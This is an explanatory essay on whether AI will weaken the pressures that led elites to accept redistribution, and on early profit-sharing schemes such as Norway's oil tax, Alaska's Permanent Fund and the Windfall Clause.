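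Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay in California for eight years and made a deal with Meta that would help him pay California's proposed billionaire tax without losing his stake in the company. Some of Meta's shareholders sued to block the deal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *California rejects billionaire tax after Brin spends $102m to stop it*. Zuckerberg seems willing to plan for a tax that takes only money, but it is less clear how he would respond to one that reduced his control of the company. If the shareholders' objections were right, his plan would also have moved part of the burden to other shareholders.

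Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, said in May that the poorer half of earners should pay no federal income tax, but that doubling his own taxes would not help a teacher in Queens. The poorer half pays only about 3 percent of federal income tax, so his proposal would cost the government little, and he didn't offer to cover the lost revenue.

Amodei went further than Huang or Bezos by asking other rich people to support higher taxes. In his January 2026 essay, he wrote that extreme inequality justified a stronger tax policy on moral grounds. But he didn't expect the moral case to persuade billionaires, so he added what he called "a pragmatic argument", his warning about the mob, which appeals to fear.

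His warning depends on the bad tax being likely to pass. Proposition 40 was roughly the kind of tax he had in mind, since a union wrote it without the billionaires' agreement and put it directly to voters. The billionaires who ignored his advice defeated it and also won a constitutional ban on similar taxes in their state. They kept nearly all the money that a compromise would have cost them, and any union that tries again will first have to overturn the ban. Newsom, who helped them win, had warned in May that "the pitchforks [are] here", but the November result suggests that billionaires have little reason yet to accept a compromise to calm public anger.

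## Whether AI weakens the pressures behind past concessions

When Austen Chamberlain raised British taxes on the rich in 1920, strikes were widespread and millions of soldiers had recently returned from the war. The rich had needed these workers and soldiers, and had some reason to fear their anger. California's billionaires faced no such pressure in 2026. If AI takes over most work, including much of what soldiers and police do, the owners of AI may face even less pressure.

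### Strikes, schools and soldiers

A strike works if the employer would lose more by holding out than by giving in. Suppose a strike shuts down a company that makes $1 million a day. If AI systems could keep 90 percent of the business going, the same strike would cost only $100,000 a day, and the company could hold out ten times as long for the same loss. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage as employers gain AI alternatives to workers (*Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025).

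Workers may keep their leverage until late in automation, because most products depend on many tasks, and people who do the one task that machines can't do can stop all the others. Trammell and Patel accept that if labour remained a bottleneck for some important goods, demand for it would soar. A few thousand data centre technicians might then be able to do more damage by striking than a million office workers can today. But they might use that power only to raise their own pay, and a small, well-paid group has little reason to demand higher taxes on the rich. They would also lose that power once machines could do their work.

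Employers and governments also paid for schools because they needed skilled workers. In Galor and Moav's theory, factory owners supported a school tax because literate workers made their machines more valuable. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue similarly in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of online essays, that governments pay for education partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. They concede that parents may always want human teachers for their children, but write that "there won't be an incentive to fund schools". Kulveit and colleagues expect the cuts to start before AI can do the work, because employers and students will see less point in investing in skills that it will soon match.

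Schools would probably survive in a working democracy even if AI removed their economic purpose. Voters already defend spending on the elderly, who will never repay it in taxes, and parents can vote to protect schools. Still, a government short of money might cut school spending sooner.

AI would probably have less effect on the link between mass armies and top tax rates than on a government's ability to use force at home. Most rich countries have already stopped relying on mass armies, and top rates have fallen. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't do too much harm to the people it recruits its soldiers and police from, because those soldiers and police may refuse orders or let others overthrow it. Replacing them with automated forces would weaken that restraint.

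Drago and Laine give a much older example. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors, who dominated the battlefield, could have bronze weapons. Iron later made it possible to arm whole armies, and power spread and inequality fell. Drago and Laine expect drones to favour the state against an armed uprising, as bronze favoured the charioteers. Cheap drones could also arm rebels, as iron did, but rebels would first have to build them undetected by a government with AI surveillance.

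### Revolt

AI could make revolt more attractive but less likely to succeed. In Acemoglu and Robinson's simplest model, revolts always succeed, and the poor gain from one if the rich take a larger share of the economy than the revolt would destroy. Suppose instead that a revolt can fail and leave the rebels with nothing. In the earlier example, a poor person earned $40,000 and would earn $50,000 after a successful revolt, so rebelling made sense only if it had at least an 80 percent chance of success. If AI raised the share going to the rich from 60 to 95 percent of the same total, the poor person would earn $5,000, and a 10 percent chance would be enough.

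Desperate people will therefore accept poor odds, but AI could make the odds much worse than 10 percent. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government. The elite would then not need to buy off the poor, however unequal the country became.

Trammell and Patel suggest that even if ordinary people lose the power that comes from being needed for production, they may keep the power that comes from being able to destroy things. AI may make destruction easier, for example by helping people engineer viruses. They imagine a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay $100,000 a year. This is a crime today, but they consider that a political fact that could change. According to Mowshowitz, Kulveit replied that the human share of the capacity for violence will also fall to zero, so threats will stop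 working. Even if he is wrong, the power to destroy seems a poor basis for redistribution, because it favours the most reckless people over the majority and gives governments a strong reason to watch everyone.

### States that live off AI

Drago and Laine combine these losses into one argument, which they call the intelligence curse. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, and they can threaten those in power through votes or revolt. AI that replaces workers would remove the first reason, because states would get their revenue from AI companies instead of from wages. It would also weaken the second by making revolt easier to prevent. They expect powerful organisations to then stop investing in ordinary people.

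Their main evidence comes from rentier states, which get their income from natural resources such as oil instead of from taxing their citizens' work. Many of these states are badly governed and have poor populations, a pattern economists call the resource curse. But the results vary widely across the four cases in the table, all taken from Drago and Laine.

| Country | Dependence on natural resources | What happened to ordinary people |
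|---|---|---|
| Norway | Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue | Second-highest score in the world on the Human Development Index |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Mining supplies about a third of state revenue | 73.5% lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 |
| Oman | Slightly above $8,000 per person a year, 1995–2014 | Deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, 1971–2010 |
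| Equatorial Guinea | About the same as Oman | Deaths of young children fell from 263 to 109 per 1,000 births, 1971–2010 |

Norway and the Congo depend on resources to about the same degree, so dependence alone can't explain why their people live so differently. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that strong democracies did not. This gives the United States and Europe a better chance of staying democratic than the comparison with oil states first suggests, although most of the world's people live under weaker institutions.

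Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both autocracies, each under the same ruler since the 1970s. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, arguing that rulers who feared an uprising built welfare states while those who felt safe kept the money. This strongly supports the view that elites concede only under threat, and it makes the prospect of AI policing more worrying. Drago and Laine doubt that other autocracies could follow Oman's example, because a ruler with AI surveillance would have much less to fear and could return to repression at any time.

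Some researchers doubt that the resource curse is a general rule. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that much of the apparent worldwide link between oil and autocracy comes from historical events particular to the Middle East and North Africa. People who apply the idea to AI sometimes exaggerate it. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the text that AI systems process, describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong.

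Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, since oil runs out and oil states still need some people to run them, while AI keeps improving and could replace officials and soldiers too. They also argue that a state that taxed AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind its rivals. That argument is much stronger against the generous income that Musk has promised than against a small, fixed guarantee, which growth makes so cheap that hardly any state would lose to a rival by paying for it.

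They accept that abundance could keep people alive and comfortable even if those people lost all their power. But they argue that greed and competition have no natural stopping point, so nobody should trust an arrangement that leaves them powerless. Their argument is weakest where it treats economic return and fear as the only reasons to look after people. In an earlier essay, Laine gave a longer list that included the moral changes of the Enlightenment and greater wealth, since poor societies couldn't afford to help many people. He expected AI to make such help much more affordable.

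### What happens to the vote

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that governments, economies and cultures mostly serve people, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human workers, taxpayers and officials. They argue that AI weakens both kinds of influence as it replaces people, and that the losses reinforce each other. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on politics, and the resulting policies can help it replace more.

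On this account, elections could continue while votes lost most of their effect. Elected politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing laws mean. Citizens who paid little tax and did no essential work would also find it harder to punish a government that ignored them or took away their rights. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might live well on basic income or investments, and be rich by today's standards, as optimists about redistribution expect, but lose their say over how the economy and the government work. In the worst version, people couldn't meet even their basic needs, because AI systems would outbid them for land and energy.

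The most doubtful step is the claim that governments have stayed responsive more because they need their people than because of elections. Nobody can test this directly, because no large state has ever been able to do without its people. The history of taxes on the rich gives the claim some support, since winning the vote seldom raised top tax rates and mass war did. The elderly are some evidence against it, because they do little paid work and don't fight, yet have protected their benefits for decades by voting. But they live among relatives who work and pay taxes, so their success doesn't show that an electorate with no economic importance could do the same.

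### Inequality without a limit

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel ask what happens if nobody redistributes. Today, extra machines lose value when there are too few workers to use them, so the rich can't keep widening the gap forever just by buying more machines. Robots that could do all the work would remove that limit.

Capital is spread much more unequally than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. As pay disappeared, income inequality would rise toward the level of wealth inequality.

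Wealth inequality would then keep rising, because rich people save more and can invest in private companies closed to ordinary savers. If one family's fortune grew 8 percent a year and everyone else's grew 6 percent, its relative wealth would double about every 37 years, and no rise in wages would correct it. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep tax on capital, agreed between countries, could stop this.

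Such a tax would also become harder to enforce. Owners can escape a national tax by putting their new investment in other countries. By one calculation, an investor who does this needs around a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one if capital earns 5 percent a year, but only a year if it earns 100 percent. Voters might therefore keep full control of their government and still lose their ability to tax AI's owners.

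Trammell and Patel nonetheless think redistribution could become politically easier while democracy lasts. If machines did the work, high taxes would no longer discourage people from doing it, and voters tend to see inherited fortunes as less fair than earned ones.

### Replies to the pessimists

Mowshowitz thought Trammell and Patel had assumed away the most important political questions. Their scenario requires that people rather than AI systems still own most capital, that everyone respects property rights even over whole galaxies, and that a human government can still collect taxes. If voters remained in control while inequality became extreme, he would expect them to redistribute massively or confiscate the largest fortunes. If they lost control, whoever gained it would decide whether to redistribute, and anyone without capital would depend on charity. In his view, the survival of democratic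 control matters far more than the rate of return on capital.

Scott Alexander, replying to Laine, also thought it quite likely that governments would step in. He suggested that voters may oppose wealth taxes today because capitalism drives growth, but may be less generous toward "immortal unemployed plutocrats". The California vote is only weak evidence against his view, because most voters in 2026 still had jobs and many worried about their retirement accounts. Alexander advised ensuring that the government stays democratic and settling early whether an AI system should obey its maker or the government when they disagree.

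Economists have questioned whether labour will lose so much. Albrecht, who thinks workers will probably keep some share of income, warned that taxing capital heavily during the transition would hurt them, because less investment means lower pay. If workers do keep a share, they will also keep some power to strike, since an economy that pays them even 30 percent of its income still can't run without them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argued that automating highly paid jobs such as law and consulting could reduce inequality, because everyone else would pay less for those services, though this would help only people who still have an income of their own.

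Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but want governments to focus on reforming institutions. If they are right, workers and voters will keep their leverage longer than the pessimists fear. The extra time alone would not make them use that leverage, and slow change can also make its loss hard to notice.

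### What the US government could do in 2026

So far, states have kept a great deal of power over AI companies. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for the company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but considered the flaw too minor to justify withdrawing a product. It complied anyway and cut off every customer. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

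OpenAI, too, gave only a small group of American companies access to its GPT-5.6 model, apparently at the government's request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, called the result a licensing system that companies couldn't refuse. An executive order that month had promised only a voluntary programme. The administration reportedly finished the rules in early August but kept them secret, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

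California's billionaires defeated a tax by spending $378 million, whereas Anthropic lost the use of its best products in one evening. This is partly because a tax has to survive a campaign or a vote in a legislature, where money helps, while the Commerce Department could act alone. The government also asked Anthropic only to stop selling something, and taking a share of its profits would have needed a law.

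The legal basis for the wider system is also weak. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that courts would block compulsory licensing unless an existing law or a new one from Congress authorized it. Companies may still prefer to cooperate rather than sue a government that can delay their next product. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that officials who can delay a company's revenue can also extract concessions from it.

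### Whether that power serves redistribution

The government used its power over Anthropic for security, but there are signs that it can use the same power for redistribution. In early June 2026, President Trump planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans shares in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half. No legal mechanism existed for either plan. On July 2, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies give a public fund 5 percent of their shares.

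The suggestion surfaced within days of the government lifting its controls on Anthropic. The timing is weak evidence of an exchange of shares for goodwill, because Altman has wanted to spread the ownership of companies since at least 2021. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspected that the companies might want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. If he is right, they would be sharing because they needed something from the state, much as Sweden's employers accepted strong unions in return for control of their firms.

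The amount would also be small at first. Five percent of OpenAI, at the $850 billion valuation that Stan reported, is worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. Half the company would come to about $1,250 per person. If AI companies came to earn a big part of the country's income, these sums could become large, and a 5 percent stake would grow in value without any new concession from the owners.

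Public shares in AI companies could also worsen the intelligence curse. A government that earned dividends from them would have the same reason as an oil state to protect its source of income, and less reason to care whether its citizens had work. Paying the dividends directly to citizens would reduce the danger, because voters would notice if a later government tried to keep the money.

Public anger still matters to the people who run the government. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports Trump's argument that Americans would like AI better if they benefited from its success. Politicians have reason to make that argument only while voters can act on their dislike. Governments may well keep their power over AI companies, which need land, electricity and permission to sell, and they will want more control as their countries come to depend on AI for security. Meanwhile, the public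 could lose its influence over the government. *Position* therefore urges governments to pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Those taxes would help only as long as later governments, with less reason to fear voters, kept them in place.

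## Agreeing to share before the money arrives: oil funds and the Windfall Clause

Governments that tax AI early have another advantage, because the people who would pay have not yet made the money. A rule for sharing money takes nothing from anyone until the money exists, and nobody yet knows for certain who will have to pay. California's billionaires, by contrast, knew roughly what Proposition 40 would cost them when they fought it. Oil states have made such early rules for more than half a century, and in 2020 researchers at Oxford proposed one for AI companies.

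### Norway

In 1963 Norway declared that any oil or gas under its part of the seabed belonged to the state, though nobody had found any yet. Companies could drill only with a state licence. After the first big discovery, in 1969, the government set up its own oil company, Statoil (now Equinor), and for years gave it at least half of every new licence.

The heavy taxes came later. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and in 1975 Norway's parliament added a special tax on petroleum profits. Some of the companies that paid it had held licences since 1965 and had never agreed to the tax. Norway owned the oil and raised the price of access once the oil turned out to be valuable, rather than relying on a promise the companies had made before they got rich.

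According to Norskpetroleum's official guide, *The petroleum tax system*, a company with 100 kroner of profit now pays 22 kroner in ordinary company tax. It then pays 71.8 percent of the remaining 78 kroner, or 56 kroner, in special tax, so the state gets 78 kroner in all. The authorities expect about 386 billion kroner (some $43 billion) from these taxes in 2026.

Companies keep investing at this tax rate because the state shares their costs as well as their profits through the special tax. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a new field. It can deduct the whole sum at once, which cuts its special tax by $71.8 million, so it puts up only $28.2 million of its own money. If the field later brings in $130 million, the special tax takes $93.3 million and the company keeps $36.7 million. That is a 30 percent return on its own money, the same as it would have made without the special tax.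 If the company has no profits to deduct the cost from, the state pays it the $71.8 million instead.

This is close to the tax on rents that Korinek and Lockwood recommended for an economy run by AI. A government that copied it would have to cover more than two-thirds of the cost of every new data centre, including those that never made a profit.

The 78 percent rate has lasted since 1992. KPMG's *A Guide to Norwegian Petroleum Taxation* (2018) noted that neither the high oil prices before mid-2014 nor the steep fall afterwards had changed the system. When parliament cut the ordinary company tax from 28 to 23 percent between 2013 and 2018, it raised the special tax to keep the combined rate at 78 percent. But the companies still have some influence. In 2020, when the pandemic lowered oil prices, parliament gave them temporary tax breaks so that they would not postpone their projects.

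Norway saves most of its oil money in a fund, which held 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), by the Norwegian public broadcaster NRK. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026) put it at more than $2 trillion and called it the largest such fund in the world. That is nearly 4 million kroner, or roughly $440,000, for each of Norway's 5.6 million people.

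Since 2001, Norwegian governments have followed a rule to spend only the fund's expected long-run return, now put at 3 percent a year. The money goes through the ordinary budget, not to citizens as cheques. Parliament could drop the rule with a simple vote, and it has allowed more spending in crises. The fund no longer depends much on oil. In the first half of 2026 it earned 1,753 billion kroner on its investments and received only 89 billion in new money, according to *The investments*, a report by the fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management.

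### Alaska

Alaska became a state in 1959, and Congress let it choose a large area of federal land. It chose land that included Prudhoe Bay, where in 1968 companies found the largest oil field in North America. The state earned $900 million from an auction of drilling rights the next year and spent it within a few years. Many residents thought the state had wasted the money. In 1976 Alaskans voted by about two to one for a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. Politicians may invest that money but can't spend it.

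The amendment protects only the fund's principal. The legislature decides what to do with the earnings, and since 1982 it has used part of them to pay a yearly dividend to nearly every resident. The payment is typically between $1,000 and $2,000, according to Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution*, an essay for the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing the gains from AI. Yelizarova points out that Alaskans have no ownership rights in the fund, so the state can reduce or stop the dividend.

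For decades politicians hardly dared touch the dividend. In 1999 they asked voters whether the government could use some of the fund's earnings, and about 83 percent said no. After the oil price collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend in 2016, cutting each person's payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend has to compete for money in the yearly budget like other state spending.

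Walker ended his re-election campaign in 2018, when polls put him third. The winner, Mike Dunleavy, had promised full dividends and repayment of the money withheld from earlier ones, but the legislature never provided everything he had promised. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, when a dollar bought more than three times as much.

Alaska's dividend shrank without oil billionaires having to campaign against it. The state had abolished its income tax in 1980, so when oil money ran short, its main choices were to cut the dividend or introduce a new tax. Cutting the dividend by $1,000 a person costs a family of four a tenth of its income if it earns $40,000, but only 0.4 percent if it earns $1 million. An income tax would have taken a larger share from richer families. Setting the money aside in advance postponed the conflict between richer and poorer Alaskans but didn't end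 it. The fund's principal, which the state constitution protects, has fared better than the dividend, and the whole fund is now worth more than $80 billion.

### What public ownership needs

In Equatorial Guinea, as in Norway, the state owned the oil. President Teodoro Obiang had taken power in a coup in 1979, long before large-scale production began in the 1990s. In 2004 US Senate investigators reported that Riggs Bank in Washington had managed accounts and loans of nearly $700 million for the country's government, its officials and their families. Withdrawals from the main oil account needed the signatures of the president and either his son or his nephew. In 2017 a French court convicted another son, by then vice-president, of laundering stolen public money. Ordinary people gained little from public ownership because they had no control over the government that owned the oil.

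Ownership can also fail to help people who have to sell what they own. Yelizarova describes how Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union fell. Most people needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became oligarchs. Yelizarova thinks Czechoslovakia did better because it taught people what the vouchers were worth, although Czech fund managers later stripped many of the companies of their assets. Alaskans can't sell their future dividends, so they can't lose them in a cheap sale.

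Norway and Alaska had several advantages. The public owned the oil before anyone knew how much it was worth, the government already answered to voters, and no rich local family owned the fields. Most of the companies that paid were foreign or from other states, so they had few votes where the taxes were set, and they couldn't move the oil fields elsewhere.

AI companies already have private owners, many of whom vote and make political donations in the country that would tax them. The companies can also build their next data centre abroad. The closest thing to a public claim on AI is the argument that companies trained it on work that everybody else produced. Senator Bernie Sanders makes this argument in a June 2026 bill, which attributes AI's value to "humanity's collective intelligence", according to Gadget Review's *Bernie Sanders New AI Bill Could Give Americans $1,000 Every Year*. Many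 people may find this fair, but the state has never owned the knowledge in books and websites as it owns a seabed, so it would have to take a share of the companies from their existing owners.

### The Windfall Clause

An AI company could instead promise, before it has made large profits, to share them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract in which a company agrees to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The company would sign it with a separate organisation, which would receive the money, spend it for the benefit of humanity and have the right to sue if the company didn't pay. One version of this organisation is a trust in which every living person has an equal share.

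The payment depends on the company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of world output, so the clause applies only to extraordinary profits even if the whole economy grows. In O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profit up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on the part between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

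Suppose a company's profit equals 2 percent of world output. It pays nothing on the first 0.1 percentage points, 1 percent of the next 0.9 points, and 20 percent of the last point. The total is 0.209 percent of world output, or about a tenth of its profit. The table applies the schedule to today's world output and population.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of its profit that the company gives away | Total payment | Payment per person on Earth |
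|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 1% | 0.9% | $11 billion | $1 |
| 2% | 10% | $251 billion | $30 |
| 10% | 18% | $2.2 trillion | $262 |
| 20% | 34% | $8.2 trillion | $984 |

A company earning $2.4 trillion a year in profit would be far more profitable than any in history, yet its payment would come to $30 a person. Payments of this size would fall far short of the $5,000-a-year guarantee discussed earlier, unless output grew enormously or several companies reached the top bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause partly because they doubted that governments would agree to tax AI profits and share the money across borders, but they didn't mean it to replace taxes.

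The Windfall Clause includes a 1 percent bracket so that companies would get used to paying while the sums were small. These early payments would also help to prove in court that the companies had meant to be bound. In 2020 the only company in that bracket was Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Alphabet, Google's parent, has since grown enough to qualify, though it would owe only a few hundred million dollars a year.

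### Why the promise is cheap

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated what the promise would cost a company that signed in 2019 and had a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. With those earnings, it would owe about $488 billion a year under the schedule. They reduced the value of each payment by 10 percent for every year of delay, which made the payments worth about $65 billion in total in 2019. A 1 percent chance of owing that much has an expected cost of $650 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The more usual way of discounting at 10 percent, dividing by 1.1 for each year of delay, gives an expected cost of about $1.1 billion.

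The table repeats their calculation for the same company as the windfall gets nearer and more likely.

| Chance of the windfall | Years until it starts | Expected cost of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | $0.65 billion |
| 10% | 10 | $170 billion |
| 50% | 5 | $1.4 trillion |
| Certain | 1 | $4.4 trillion |

A company might willingly sign in the situation shown in the first row, but go to great lengths to escape the agreement in the situation shown in the last. This is a commitment problem. It also means that a company that looks likely to win has the least reason to sign, and O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that the chance to get signatures could pass.

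*The Windfall Clause* argues that signing could bring a company goodwill from customers, help it hire researchers who care about the effects of their work, and make governments less likely to seize its profits. It predicts that a company with windfall profits and millions of unemployed people around it would face a heavy tax or expropriation anyway. This last argument relies on a threat, much like Amodei's warning to billionaires, and it weakens if AI makes public anger easier to ignore.

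### Whether it would be legal

Company directors in the United States have to act in the company's interests, so shareholders might sue over a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues thought the promise would survive a lawsuit in Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts generally let directors make reasonable donations. Their guide to what is reasonable is the tax code, which limits a company's deduction for gifts to 10 percent of its taxable income.

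A company that paid under the clause could easily exceed that limit. But O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the directors agreed to it. They compared the promise to share options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options from which he later made more than $5.3 billion before tax. Paying him that much in cash would have been absurd for a company that investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, but the options were probably reasonable when the company granted them.

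Delaware courts also normally expect shareholders to bring a challenge of this kind within three years of the decision, and later payments under the same contract don't restart that period. If a company signed decades before its windfall, its shareholders would probably be too late to object by the time the payments became large.

This reasoning holds only for a company that signs early. Directors who already expected trillions in profit would find it much harder to call the cost small.

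### Ways out

O'Keefe and colleagues considered several ways in which a company could avoid paying, and proposed a defence against each.

| Way out | Proposed defence |
|---|---|
| Move profits to a parent company or subsidiary that hasn't signed | Bind the parent and count the profits of the whole group |
| Pay the money to shareholders first | The law forbids dividends that ignore a binding debt |
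| Sell the AI to a company that hasn't signed | The sale price counts as profit, so the clause still applies |
| Use wealth and AI to defeat or corrupt the courts | Choose a country with strong courts and give the recipients access to the company's AI |

They were least confident about the last of these, because a company that owed large payments would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world and could bribe or threaten lawmakers and judges. They admitted that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

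Jan Leike, who later led safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, thought that even honest courts might fail to enforce the clause. In *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*, a 2020 critique that O'Keefe published two years later, he imagined a company with $11 trillion in yearly profit that was willing to spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year. The clause's drafters might have $10 million. He cited McDonald's, which spent several million dollars suing two campaigners who had about £30,000 for their defence. McDonald's outspent them by less than a thousand to one, while the imagined AI company could outspend the drafters by a million to one.

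His figures are too high for the illustrative schedule, under which that company would owe about $2 trillion, but the mismatch would still be huge. One reader replied that hiring more lawyers brings diminishing returns, and that beyond some point a case depends on the judge and the evidence. O'Keefe suggested making the company pay the other side's legal fees. He also wanted to turn the promise into a financial security, like a bond, because investors and courts have long experience enforcing them.

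*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, describes a different weakness. A company on the verge of a windfall can pay what it promised, or break the contract and let a court decide what it owes. If it breaks the contract early, a judge may find the future windfall too speculative and award almost nothing. The court could order the company to keep its promise, but judges often prefer to award money, and they won't undo a sale to a buyer who acted in good faith. If the promise were worth $488 billion and a court would enforce it in full only 40 percent of the time, the company would expect to save about $290 billion by breaking the contract, even after $5 billion in legal fees.

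One of the student's suggestions was that the company promise a unique kind of share instead of cash, since English courts are more willing to make someone hand over a thing that money can't replace.

### Would companies join, and would they stay?

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used game theory to study when companies would want such a deal in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. In their model, companies race to build an extremely powerful AI system. Taking care slows a company down, but a careless winner can cause a disaster that leaves everybody with nothing. The more the companies hate losing to each other, the less care they take.

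Under the clause, part of the winner's prize goes to good causes that the losers also value somewhat, so losing is less painful and companies have less reason to cut corners. Bova and colleagues assumed that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company gives up money while its rivals keep theirs.

In the model, the leading company's level of care, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster, is its lead over the next company divided by the strength of the rivalry, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose there are two companies, the lead is 0.2, and each thinks a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster is then 0.2/0.5, or 40 percent. If the winner has to give away a share *τ* (tau) of the prize, and the companies think losing money to good causes is 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the strength of the rivalry shrinks to:

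0.5 × (1 − *τ*) / (1 − 0.4 × *τ*)

The table shows the result for different pledges. A payoff of 1 would mean winning the whole prize without any risk.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 100% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both companies do better with any of these pledges than without one, because the extra safety is worth more to them than the money they pledge. Bova and colleagues found the same over a wide range of assumptions, and the companies gained most when the race was most dangerous. They also found that companies would rarely want to abandon the clause after learning who was ahead.

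But the leader in the table would want to renegotiate a 100 percent pledge, because the race is already as safe as it can be at 71 percent and giving more only costs the leader money. Bova and colleagues acknowledged that a company signing such a pledge before it knew it would be in front would later push for a weaker one.

A company with a big enough lead would want to leave the clause altogether. If the lead in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the leader would take full care even without the clause and have a payoff of 1, compared with 0.60 under the full pledge. The company most likely to earn the windfall can therefore have the most to gain from leaving.

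The model also ends when somebody wins. By then the danger has passed, and the winner has no reason within the model to hand over the money. Whether the winner pays depends on the courts. Bova and colleagues recognised this and treated enforcement as a separate problem.

### Does the clause make the race worse?

Larks, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023) that the clause could make companies race harder. Most of a large company's profits normally go to its shareholders, including people with pension savings. Larks expected that under the clause, the chief executive would in practice decide which causes received the windfall, and many chief executives have strong political views.

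Take a founder who owns 10 percent of a company that has to give away half its profit.

| | Profit the founder can spend on anything | Profit the founder can direct to causes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the clause | 10% | 0% |
| With the clause | 5% | 50% |

A founder who wants to change the world might prefer the second row and would then have more reason to win. Rivals would have more reason to stop that founder, because the money could fund causes they detest and their own shares in the winner would be worth less.

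O'Keefe and colleagues never proposed letting the chief executive choose who gets the money. In all the arrangements they sketched, it goes to a separate body, such as a trust for everyone's benefit. Larks answered that no signatory was known to have set up a legally binding trust, and that management would have a lot of say over who ran one anyway. Putting the board in charge wouldn't help much either, because many technology founders dominate their boards.

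Larks's remedy was to fix the recipients in advance, ideally the same ones for every company. Equal cash payments to everybody would leave a founder little say over where the money goes and give rivals no reason to fear the payments. The objection is therefore serious only if the clause leaves the recipients open. But influence over the money may be part of why founders would sign, so a clause that removes it could be harder to get signed.

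O'Keefe and colleagues accepted a related criticism, that the clause shares the profits but leaves control of the AI in private hands. Keeping control may make owners more willing to accept the clause, as it made Swedish owners more willing to accept redistribution before the unions asked for shares.

### What has happened since

No leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, although OpenAI once capped its investors' profits and Anthropic has its own plans for giving. In *The Intelligence Dividend*, Jason Valenti, a product manager, proposed a stricter version of the clause. A company would pay 1 percent on profit above 0.25 percent of world output, 10 percent above 0.5 percent and 25 percent above 1 percent. A company earning 2 percent of world output would pay about 15 percent of its profit, compared with 10 percent under the original.

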